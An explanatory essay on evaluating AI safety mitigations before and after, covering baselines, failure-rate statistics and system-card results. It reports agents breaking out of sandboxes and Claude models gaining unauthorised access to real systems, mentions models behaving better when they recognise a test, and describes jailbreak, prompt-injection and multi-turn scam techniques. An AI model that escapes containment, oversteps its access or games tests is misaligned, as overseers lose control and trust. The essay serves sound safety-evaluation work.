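# Measuring Whether AI Safety Mitigations Work: Before-and-After Evaluation and Release Decisions

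## What before-and-after safety testing measures

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before release. They might count how often a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, or how often an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. If the count is too high, the company changes something and runs the test again. The difference between the two results is the company's main evidence that the change worked, and it considers that evidence when deciding whether to release the model.

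Suppose a developer writes 1,000 prompts that ask a chatbot for harmful help, and the chatbot gives a harmful answer to 200 of them. The developer trains the model on examples of refusing such requests, tests the new version on the same 1,000 prompts, and gets 20 harmful answers. The developer can stop there, or read those 20 answers, work out what their prompts have in common, and then train and measure again. Developers often repeat this process several times before release.

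The refusal training in this example is a mitigation, meaning any change a developer makes to lower a risk. "Safeguard" is a narrower term. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Training a chatbot to refuse weapons questions fits both definitions. Training a coding agent not to delete files that nobody asked it to touch is a mitigation but not a safeguard, because the user isn't trying to cause harm and may well be the victim.

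The failure rate is the share of test cases in which the unwanted behaviour occurs. In the example, it fell from 20% to 2%. A grader decides which answers count as harmful. The grader can be a person, a small classifier, or another language model that checks each answer against a written rubric.

The baseline is whatever the developer compares the mitigated model with. In the example, it is the same chatbot before refusal training. In published results, it is often the company's previous release. For example, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 when it released the newer model in July 2026. This comparison is useful to a customer who wants to know whether the new product is safer, for whatever reason. It is much less useful for finding out whether a particular mitigation had any effect, because the two models differ in many other ways. Measuring that effect requires testing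 the same model with and without the mitigation. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish both results.

Most of the public numbers come from system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's safety tests and safeguards at release. So the company that sells the model usually chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results. System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and amended it on three later dates that month, once to correct scores on a health benchmark it had run with the wrong configuration.

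### Changes to the model and changes to the system around it

A developer can lower the failure rate by changing the model, usually through further training, or by changing the system around it, such as by filtering inputs and outputs, watching accounts for abuse, or limiting access. A successful change to the model stops it from giving the harmful answer, but if only the system changes, the model would still give that answer to anyone who got past the filter.

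OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) already distinguishes changes to the model from system safety. The model changes it lists include removing erotic text from the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. The system safety measures include usage policies, classifiers that flag violations, and warnings, suspensions and bans for users who keep trying to break the rules. *Path to Astra* (2026) similarly combines refusals trained into the model with system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse. The *International AI Safety Report*, in its second key update (2025), calls this strategy defence-in-depth, since another layer may still catch a problem when one fails.

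A test result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layers were switched on. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests on GPT-6 Astra without the system-level safeguards, so those scores describe only the model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks with and without safeguards. Without them, it was somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most of the tests. With them, the two models performed about the same. Someone who saw only the second result would wrongly conclude that little had changed between the models, and that mistake would matter a lot if the safeguards failed. The distinction matters even more for models that people download and run on their own machines, because the company's filters and account bans do not apply there.

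### Absolute and relative reduction

Write r0 for the failure rate before the mitigation and r1 for the failure rate after it. Developers report the improvement in one of two ways:

absolute reduction = r0 − r1

relative reduction = 1 − r1/r0

In the made-up case, r0 is 0.20 and r1 is 0.02. The absolute reduction is 0.18, or 18 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 1 − 0.02/0.20 = 0.90, or 90%. The relative figure is the absolute one divided by r0. Since r0 cannot exceed 1, the relative figure is always at least as large as the absolute one, so quoting it tends to make the mitigation look better.

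It also hides the starting point. Each row below is a 90% relative reduction.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Absolute reduction | Harmful answers left per million such requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45 points | 50,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 points | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.009 points | 10 |

A model whose failure rate falls from 50% to 5% has improved enormously but is still easy to misuse. At a 5% failure rate, a person who makes twenty independent attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.95^20). A model that starts at 0.01% may also improve, but the developer would have trouble showing it, because a test of 1,000 prompts would most likely find no failures before or after. Neither formula accounts for how bad a failure is. Ten harmful answers per million might be acceptable for rude jokes but far too many for usable instructions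 for a biological weapon.

Published results show how much absolute and relative reductions in failures can differ. In cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request that the model did not refuse counts as a failure, the failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, a drop of 32.5 percentage points, or 79% in relative terms. OpenAI also reported that robustness to prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate there fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, which is a larger relative reduction (94%) but a smaller absolute one (about 3.6 points).

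Both companies tend to publish success rates, which makes small failure rates hard to compare by eye. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, and described the improvement as slight. The gain was about 1.5 percentage points, but the failure rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. I would not call either description misleading, provided the reader gets both rates.

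The starting rate also depends on how the prompts were chosen. For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI instructed attacker models to write prompts that would break earlier GPT models, and it notes that the older models' lower scores on them are expected. Prompts collected because the old model failed on them will make that model look bad. A new model can then look better partly because the prompts it fails on are not in the collection.

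### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-4 is an early public example of the before-and-after comparison. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe it. Its analysis focused on two versions. GPT-4-early was trained to follow instructions and had minimal safety mitigations. GPT-4-launch, released to the public in March 2023, was trained further to be helpful and harmless. OpenAI chose GPT-4-early as the "before" version over the raw model, which had learned only to predict text, because the experts had found the raw model hard to work with.

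Much of the further training was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI added a second reward signal from a GPT-4 classifier, which graded each answer against a written rubric and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

OpenAI showed the result mainly through pairs of answers from the early and launch versions. Asked about making a dangerous chemical at home, the early version supplied steps and the launch version refused. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also gives an example of the opposite change, in which an early version refuses to say where to find cheap cigarettes and the latest one suggests some shops. OpenAI said it had cherry-picked the examples in the system card, but they still include a poor response from the launch version.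 Asked to reword an antisemitic statement so that Twitter would not remove it, the launch version produced a softened version of the statement.

The best-known numbers from the release compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the previous generation, rather than comparing these two versions. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a public set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, GPT-4 produced it 0.73% of the time and GPT-3.5 6.48%, a relative reduction of 89%. OpenAI credited its mitigations, which probably explain much of the improvement, but GPT-4 was also a more capable model, and these figures cannot separate the two effects. The results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, are closer to a true before-and-after comparison. Accuracy rose from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%, but OpenAI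 noted in a footnote to the technical report that it had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions had ended up in the later training data.

A year later Microsoft used the same models on both sides of the comparison. Phi-3 is a family of small language models, the smallest of which can run on a phone. Microsoft, in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), described how it made them safer through a "break-fix" cycle with five stages:

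1. The developers assemble safety training data, some of it public and some of it written in response to earlier findings.
2. They mix this with ordinary training data and fine-tune the model.
3. They score the resulting versions on benchmarks and choose release candidates.
4. A separate red team, whose job is to attack the model, tries to draw harmful content out of the candidates with direct requests, encoded text, public jailbreaks and long conversations.
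5. The developers identify the weaknesses and use them to plan the next round of training.

After several rounds, Microsoft ran a set of the red team's prompts through the models with and without the safety training. Harmful content fell by 75% on average. Microsoft warned that the underlying percentages were inflated because the red team had written the prompts to provoke harm. This inflation would cancel out of the relative reduction only if the training works as well on ordinary requests as on hostile ones. The result also calls for caution because the red team's findings shaped the training data, so the test was closely related to the training.

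The red team tested the original Phi-3 models only in English. When it later tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, in four languages, the model usually refused direct requests and withstood common jailbreaks in all of them. Role-play over several turns still elicited sexual and violent content in every language, including English.

The loop has changed less since then than the models have. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes rounds of jailbreak testing and repair, followed by regression tests, which repeat earlier jailbreaks to check that they no longer work. The company's latest automated red-teaming systems then try new attacks. But Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's policy, so misreading the results would do far more harm than it would have with Phi-3.

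### Rival explanations for a lower score

Developers and regulators want to build on these results. The AI Security Institute, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, for instance, offers an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Before anyone can rest such an argument on a fall from 20% to 2%, the tester has to work out what produced the fall. There are six main candidates, and several can be true at once:

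- The model's behaviour has really changed, and it would also refuse similar requests that nobody put to it.
- The fall is partly chance, since a different sample of prompts, or a second run of the same ones, would have given a different number.
- The grader made mistakes, for example by marking an answer as a refusal because it opened with an apology, when harmful instructions followed.
- The developer trained the model on the test prompts or on close copies of them, and the model learned to handle those prompts and little else.
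- The model recognised that it was in a test and behaved better than it would with real users.
- The harm moved to somewhere that nobody tested, such as another language or a longer conversation.

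## Defining the risk and choosing the baseline

A tester can choose between these explanations only if the developer has stated exactly what the mitigation should reduce, and against what baseline. "Fewer harmful answers" is too vague because it leaves open who might use the answers, how the developer will count them, and which model is the baseline.

### From a worry to a testable claim

Suppose a company worries that criminals will use its chatbot for fraud. That worry is too vague to test, but the company could test this claim: "A person with no special skills and a free account, who chats with the model for up to an hour, gets a usable script for a bank scam in fewer than 1% of conversations." The claim specifies who might cause the harm, what the harm is, which model behaviour contributes to it, and the unit for counting failures. If any of these changes, the test has to change too.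 For example, a professional fraudster with a hundred accounts will put up with far more refusals than a bored teenager, so a test for the professional should allow more attempts.

The same form of claim works for accidental harm. For a coding agent, the claim might be that when an ordinary user asks it to tidy up a project, it deletes files outside the project in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks.

The failure rate can vary widely depending on the unit counted. Suppose 50 testers each hold 20 conversations with the chatbot, trying in each one to get a usable scam script, and the chatbot replies ten times per conversation. Graders mark 150 of the 10,000 replies as harmful. Those replies fall in 60 of the 1,000 conversations, and 30 of the 50 testers get at least one. In 12 conversations, the tester gets a usable script. The company could report a failure rate of 1.5% of replies, 6% of conversations,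 1.2% of attempted tasks or 60% of attackers. For scam scripts, the rate per task is probably the most relevant. For a weapon that could kill thousands, the share of attackers who succeed matters more, because even one success is too many. The company should choose the unit before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to publish the lowest rate.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for grants, also requires testers to define a pass and a fail precisely, include cases of varying severity, and access the model the way real users do. A test through the API, the interface that programmers use, is a poor guide to risk in a consumer chatbot.

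### The AI Security Institute's five steps

In the AI Security Institute's process for evaluating misuse safeguards, the developer first states what the safeguards must achieve. It can base this requirement on its usage policy. For example, if the policy prohibits users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The institute also recommends naming the threat actors and any assumptions behind the requirement.

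Next, the developer lists its safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as account bans, keep threat actors out. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. The plan does not cover protection against theft of the model.

The third step is to gather evidence, which can include red-team attacks on the whole set of safeguards or on one component, scores on existing prompt sets, and automated attacks. The institute wants third parties either to collect some of this evidence or to check what the developer collected. The fourth step is a plan for repeating the assessment, since people keep inventing jailbreaks. Finally, the developer explains in writing why the evidence and the plan together satisfy the original requirement, and ideally shows this to outsiders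 and publishes a version without sensitive details. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds on these steps.

A developer could apparently complete all five without ever testing the model with its safeguards off. The requirement applies to the finished system, so testing that system can establish whether the developer has met it. But the test cannot show which safeguard produced the result, or how much harm would follow if one failed, so the developer needs a baseline to find out.

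### Four possible baselines

The simplest baseline is the same model with the filters and other system safeguards switched off. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the safeguards. This comparison requires no further training, and it reveals behaviour that the safeguards would hide in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that safeguards that block bad behaviour limit what the company can learn about how its models would act without them.

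SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a problem that a test of the finished product would have missed. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, received several variants of one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) in October. With full production safeguards, the model refused every request in a test about evading screening, but an early variant rarely refused when the biological classifiers were off. The classifiers had been responsible for nearly all the refusals. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

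A helpful-only model is one that its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. Comparing it with the finished product measures the combined effect of refusal training and system safeguards, but cannot separate them. The developer may have to build this model specially because, as Bowen and colleagues point out, developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, which leaves no earlier version without the refusals.

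The previous release is the most convenient baseline, and a good one for catching regressions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after it saw jailbreak resistance get worse. But too much else changes between releases for the comparison to isolate the effect of any one mitigation.

To isolate the effect of a change in training, the developer needs a control model trained in the same way but without the mitigation. Ideally, the control gets an equal amount of extra training on neutral material, in case extra training of any kind changes how often the model refuses. This is the most informative comparison for a training change and usually the most expensive. Microsoft's test of its Phi-3 models with and without safety training came close to this design.

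Anthropic's Siren test, from November 2026, includes both a comparison between releases and a controlled comparison. Siren gives an AI agent routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment) and leaves something useful just outside. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), the rate of misuse was 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. One researcher thought extra training could be a main reason for the drop, which is plausible, but the releases may also differ in other ways. Anthropic also tested recent models with and without instructions that described the sandbox and its rules. The models reached or looked outside the sandbox 21–32% of the time without the instructions and about 2% of the time or less with them. This comparison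 is much better evidence of cause because only the instructions changed.

The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. In a hypothetical example, a company adds a new round of refusal training to a chatbot that already has an output filter. The finished product gives harmful answers to 2% of the test requests.

| Baseline | Baseline failure rate | Relative reduction, to 2% | What the comparison measures |
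|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, filter off | 95% | 98% | All the safeguards together |
| Same weights, filter off | 6% | 67% | The filter |
| Previous release, filter on | 4% | 50% | Everything that changed between releases |
| Control without the new training, filter on | 2.5% | 20% | The new training |

All four reductions are correct, but only the 20% reduction measures the effect of the new training, so a company that credited the training with a 98% reduction would greatly overstate what it did.

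Even the 20% figure depends on the filter. Suppose that with the filter off, the control fails on 20% of requests and the newly trained model on 6%, a 70% reduction. The training looks weak in the finished product because the filter already catches most of the answers that the training prevents. The training will matter much more if an attacker gets around the filter, so a developer with several layers of mitigation should measure each one alone and in combination.

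### When the "before" score is too low

A baseline without safeguards should show how dangerous the model could be. It often understates the danger because testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's abilities through better prompts, tools or further training. If they ask each question only once, with a poor prompt, the model will look less capable than it is. A more patient attacker may find abilities that the company never measured.

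Leftover refusals cause a similar error. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions in a dangerous chemistry test, and the company sets its danger threshold at 60%. If the supposedly unrestricted version still refuses 30% of the questions, spread evenly over those it can and cannot answer, it scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, below the threshold. The company could catch this by counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

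Bowen and colleagues propose that a pre-mitigation model should, at a minimum, comply with every request it is able to fulfil. They found that Meta had described some models in a published cybersecurity evaluation as running "without guardrails" although the models still refused requests. Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions of Claude without saying how often they refused.

An understated baseline makes the mitigation look less useful than it is, because there seems to be less harm to remove. It also makes the model look less dangerous than it is, which is worse because the company may release it with weak safeguards or none. Bowen and colleagues recommend treating every capability score as a lower bound and leaving a safety margin above it. That is sensible, but it leaves open how large the margin should be. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a LessWrong forum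 post, says that companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even though the scores often seem strong.

### Capability and compliance

A model is dangerous to the extent that it can and will help with something harmful. Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI therefore compare a model's capability before mitigation with its compliance with harmful requests after mitigation. Each combination of capability and compliance points to a different decision.

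| | Refuses dangerous requests after mitigation | Often complies after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found before mitigation** | Probably safe to release, even for download | Possibly safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| **Dangerous capability found before mitigation** | Possibly safe through an API, if the developer protects the weights from theft | Unsafe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

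If a company reports only its model's capability, readers learn how dangerous the model could be. They still can't tell whether a dangerous model's safeguards are good enough for a restricted release, or whether a harmless model's safeguards would work on a more dangerous successor. If the company reports only compliance, readers can't tell how dangerous the model could be. A model that complies with every request may know nothing dangerous, and one that refuses every request in the test may still be disastrous once someone finds a jailbreak, fine-tunes the refusals away or steals the weights.

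Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers' reports and singled out OpenAI's system card for o1 because it gave detailed results from both before and after mitigation. Google tested only the mitigated version of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities, and said refusals had increased but gave no rate. It also let customers fine-tune the model on data of their choice, which made the safeguards trivial to remove. Anthropic reported whether its low-refusal models had crossed capability thresholds, but gave no results after mitigation. Meta summed up its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and similar weapons in one sentence that did not say which version it had tested. Alibaba published a cursory test of the mitigated Qwen-2, and DeepSeek's model card for V3 had no safety evaluation. Outside testers, including the UK institute, mostly worked with mitigated models.

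Bowen and colleagues then tested their grid on four models. They had no access to unmitigated versions, so they estimated capability with WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions test weapons-relevant knowledge but look harmless enough that the models almost never refuse them. To measure compliance, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, and graded the answers with another automated tool.

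| Model | Approximate accuracy on the chemistry questions | Approximate compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 may be safe behind an API, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might even be safe to release for download. If accuracy up to 80% is acceptable, all four could be released, and GPT-4o's high compliance would instead be a reason for concern about its successors.

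Bowen and colleagues present this as a demonstration, and it works better as one than as a measurement. They picked both thresholds for illustration, and a good score on a chemistry quiz falls far short of showing that a model could help someone make a weapon. With 39 requests, 10–15% compliance means about four to six answers. The gap between o1 and GPT-4o is still large, and a report on capability alone would have made the two models look the same.

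One objection to the proposal is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If a model cannot help with a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues answer that refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it only weakly supports delaying a model that really is harmless. They accept that their proposal mainly addresses misuse, and that capability tests reveal little about a model that deceives its developers.

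Critics could also say that creating and testing unrestricted models is itself risky. Bowen and colleagues thought strict security could deal with this, but events in 2026 have made the objection look stronger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, deliberately run without cyber safeguards for a test, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. Developers still need the unrestricted baseline, but they have to contain the model while they measure it.

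### What developers reported in 2026

Reporting has improved since the survey, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic published cybersecurity results for Claude Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards. SecureBio had access to a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards in the model or the system, the kind of access that outside testers in the survey mostly lacked.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards in separate sections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of the model's safeguards, user wellbeing and behaviour as an agent. The safeguard tests include single harmful requests, single harmless requests, requests with an ambiguous context and longer conversations. A capability score and a refusal score reported in separate sections make a before-and-after comparison only if both come from the same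 questions.

Independent rankings can mix baselines too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs downloadable models itself, without safety classifiers. This reasonably imitates what a motivated attacker would face. However, a proprietary model may score better because of a filter, so the index cannot show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably.

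### Refusal rates and longer conversations

Most of these comparisons count refusals, usually after a single prompt, but a refusal is only sometimes the safest response. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) argues that a safety test should instead measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be.

Anthropic's main example is a conversation about suicide. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal score, but people who need support and directions to human help would get neither. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic regards turning such a person away as a failure in its own right. In biology and cybersecurity, the company wants models to help with legitimate work but withhold operational details that would enable an attack. Testers therefore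 have to grade the content of answers and also count over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests.

Tests that use single prompts can miss failures because people often extract harmful information gradually. A model may handle the first message well and fail by the fifth. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user develops a romance scam under the pretence of helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could pass as innocent, but the whole conversation shows that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and react to each answer, then failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

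Anthropic bases this advice on its own experience with such tests, and other groups' measurements support it. Cisco, which has a commercial interest in AI security, attacked 15 proprietary models with single prompts and with conversations. Single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and conversations between 7.89% and 88.30%. The two methods ranked the models differently, so a buyer could not estimate a model's conversation score by scaling up its single-prompt score. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL found that some AI agents completed roughly twice as many harmful tasks when an attacker worked over several turns, as Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*.

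Transluce, a research group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in mental health crises and 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes responded poorly to role-play and creative writing about suicide. A test made up only of obvious crises would have shown the improvement but not the remaining problem.

When a single harmful reply fails a whole conversation, longer conversations are more likely to fail. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, a model fails about 10% of five-reply conversations and 33% of twenty-reply ones. A developer that lengthens its test between two releases could easily mistake this increase for a regression, so it also needs to run the old model on the new test.

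Before-and-after comparisons are also harder when a simulated user writes the prompts. Anthropic distinguishes observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which assess whether a particular change altered that behaviour. In a causal test with fixed prompts, both versions of the model get identical inputs. When a simulated user reacts to each answer, the conversations diverge after the first reply, and a model that refuses early may get harder follow-up questions than one that complies. The developer can still use the same attacker instructions, turn limit and grader for both versions, but needs to repeat each scenario many times because even the same model will have a different conversation on each run.

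## Deciding whether the change is larger than chance and grader error

Even with the right baseline, a lower failure rate may come from chance or from the grader's mistakes. A developer can estimate the size of these errors and should credit the mitigation only if the improvement exceeds them.

### Comparing the versions prompt by prompt

Suppose a developer tests a model on the same 500 prompts before and after a mitigation. The model gives 60 unsafe answers before (12%) and 45 after (9%), so the failure rate falls by 3 percentage points. These totals don't show how many prompts got a safe answer in one test and an unsafe answer in the other.

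| | Safe after | Unsafe after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe before** | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **Safe before** | 425 | 15 | 440 |
| **Total** | 455 | 45 | 500 |

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true change. If the developer repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The usual formula takes the observed change and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. Someone who knows only the two failure rates, r0 and r1, has to use the unpaired standard error:

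√(r0(1 − r0)/n + r1(1 − r1)/n) = √(0.12 × 0.88/500 + 0.09 × 0.91/500) ≈ 1.94 points

The interval runs from about −0.8 to 6.8 points. It includes zero, so the mitigation may have done nothing. Someone with the full table can use the paired standard error, where b is the number of prompts that became safe (30) and c the number that became unsafe (15):

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(45 − 225/500) / 500 ≈ 1.33 points

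With the paired formula, the interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points and excludes zero. The unpaired formula treats the two runs as if they had used different prompts, so it allows for the first 500 being harder by chance. That can't have happened here, because both runs used the same prompts. The paired formula accounts for the 455 prompts that gave the same result both times.

An exact McNemar test uses only the 45 prompts whose outcome changed. If the mitigation had no effect, each would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would occur about 3.6% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

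*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, because it requires nothing extra. Outsiders can rarely do this for safety results. In a preliminary review of nine developers' disclosures, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials, and even those numbers would permit only an unpaired analysis.

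The formulas above rely on a normal approximation, which needs plenty of data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends Bayesian intervals or better-suited conventional ones. The approximation works well enough with 45 changed prompts, but with only three it would be poor even in a test of 500, and the developer should use an exact method.

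A non-significant result is also weak evidence that nothing changed, because the test may have been too small to detect a change. A developer who wants to claim that a mitigation did no harm needs to fix a margin in advance and test whether any increase in the failure rate is smaller than that margin. *SafeStart* (2026) uses such a test to study a mitigation for models that run with fewer of their internal components to save computation. The mitigated model counts as no less safe than the original only if the upper end of a paired 90% interval for the change in its failure rate is below 3 percentage points.

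### Repeated answers and related prompts

In the example, some of the 45 changes could come from prompts on which the model's answer varies from run to run. Running each prompt several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but the benefit is limited because the noise from the choice of prompts remains. In Miller's illustration, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two answers per question then cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds.

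Averaging can help more when the developer also pairs the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, after pairing, random variation in the answers usually mattered more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of single answers could typically detect was about 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone reduced this to 8 points, and both together reduced it to 2 to 4. Wang studied mostly tests of ability, so a developer should measure both sources of variation on its own safety test before relying on a similar gain.

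Repeating each prompt also reveals failures that a single run would miss. If a prompt draws an unsafe answer 5% of the time, three attempts in a row will all be safe about 86% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found such intermittent failures in every model and at every temperature it tested. Temperature is the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Miller advises against lowering it to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour under test.

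A developer that samples ten answers to each of 500 prompts should average the ten answers to each prompt, then compare the 500 averages, because the 5,000 answers are not independent. It also has to say whether it counted prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt, but not per response, which is closer to what users experience.

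Related prompts cause the same problem. Test writers often produce ten versions of one request by changing a few words, and a model that fails on one version tends to fail on the others. Kaur describes a standard correction that multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree. If the 500 prompts came from 50 templates with ten versions each, and the before-and-after changes had a ρ of 0.1, the variance would be 1.9 times as large. The paired interval would widen to about −0.6 to 6.6 points, which would no longer be convincing evidence of an improvement.

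Corrections on real evaluations can be bigger. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, tripled once he accounted for the grouping. A developer can also calculate the interval by resampling its own data, provided it resamples whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

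All this assumes that the developer wants to know about requests beyond the ones in the test. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate needs a wider interval, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. For a safety mitigation, the wider population is nearly always the one that matters, because users will send requests that are not among the developer's 500 prompts.

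### Testing many categories at once

Developers usually report results for many kinds of harm. If a mitigation does nothing and a developer tests ten independent categories at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one "significant" change is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). A system card that reported only that category would present noise as an effect of the mitigation.

Holm's procedure corrects for this. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, never letting an adjusted value drop below the one before it. If the p-value of 3.6% above were the smallest of ten, it would become 36%. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those the developer declares significant, which suits an early search for problems better than a final claim of safety.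 *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to every comparison it has run, so users can't weaken the correction by reporting only a few.

*PresenceBench* (2026) shows how much a correction for multiple comparisons can matter. Human raters found six safety failures in 72 cases (8.3%) under one set of instructions and one in 72 (1.4%) under another. The interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 15.7 points, which included zero, and Holm's correction raised the p-value from 0.116 to 0.579. The study treats the result as a lead for further work. That seems reasonable, since a sixfold difference in safety failures deserves a larger test even when it could be due to chance.

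### Rare failures and saturated tests

Suppose the mitigated model gives no unsafe answers in 500 trials. Its true failure rate could still be 0.6%, because a model with that rate would pass all 500 about 5% of the time (0.994^500). More generally, the highest rate r consistent with n clean trials at 95% confidence solves (1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three.

A rate of 0.6% would mean 60,000 unsafe answers over 10 million requests like those in the test. The developer would need about 3 million independent trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

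Kaur argues that a clean result is still strong evidence against fairly high failure rates. A model that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. But a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing them all, and one that fails 0.01% of the time has a 95% chance. A clean run on AdvBench therefore provides very little evidence about rare catastrophic failures.

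Showing that a mitigation lowered the failure rate takes more data than setting an upper limit on that rate. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 4,670 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Testing both versions on the same prompts could reduce this to about 1,600, but only in the ideal case where the mitigation fixes some failures and never causes a new one.

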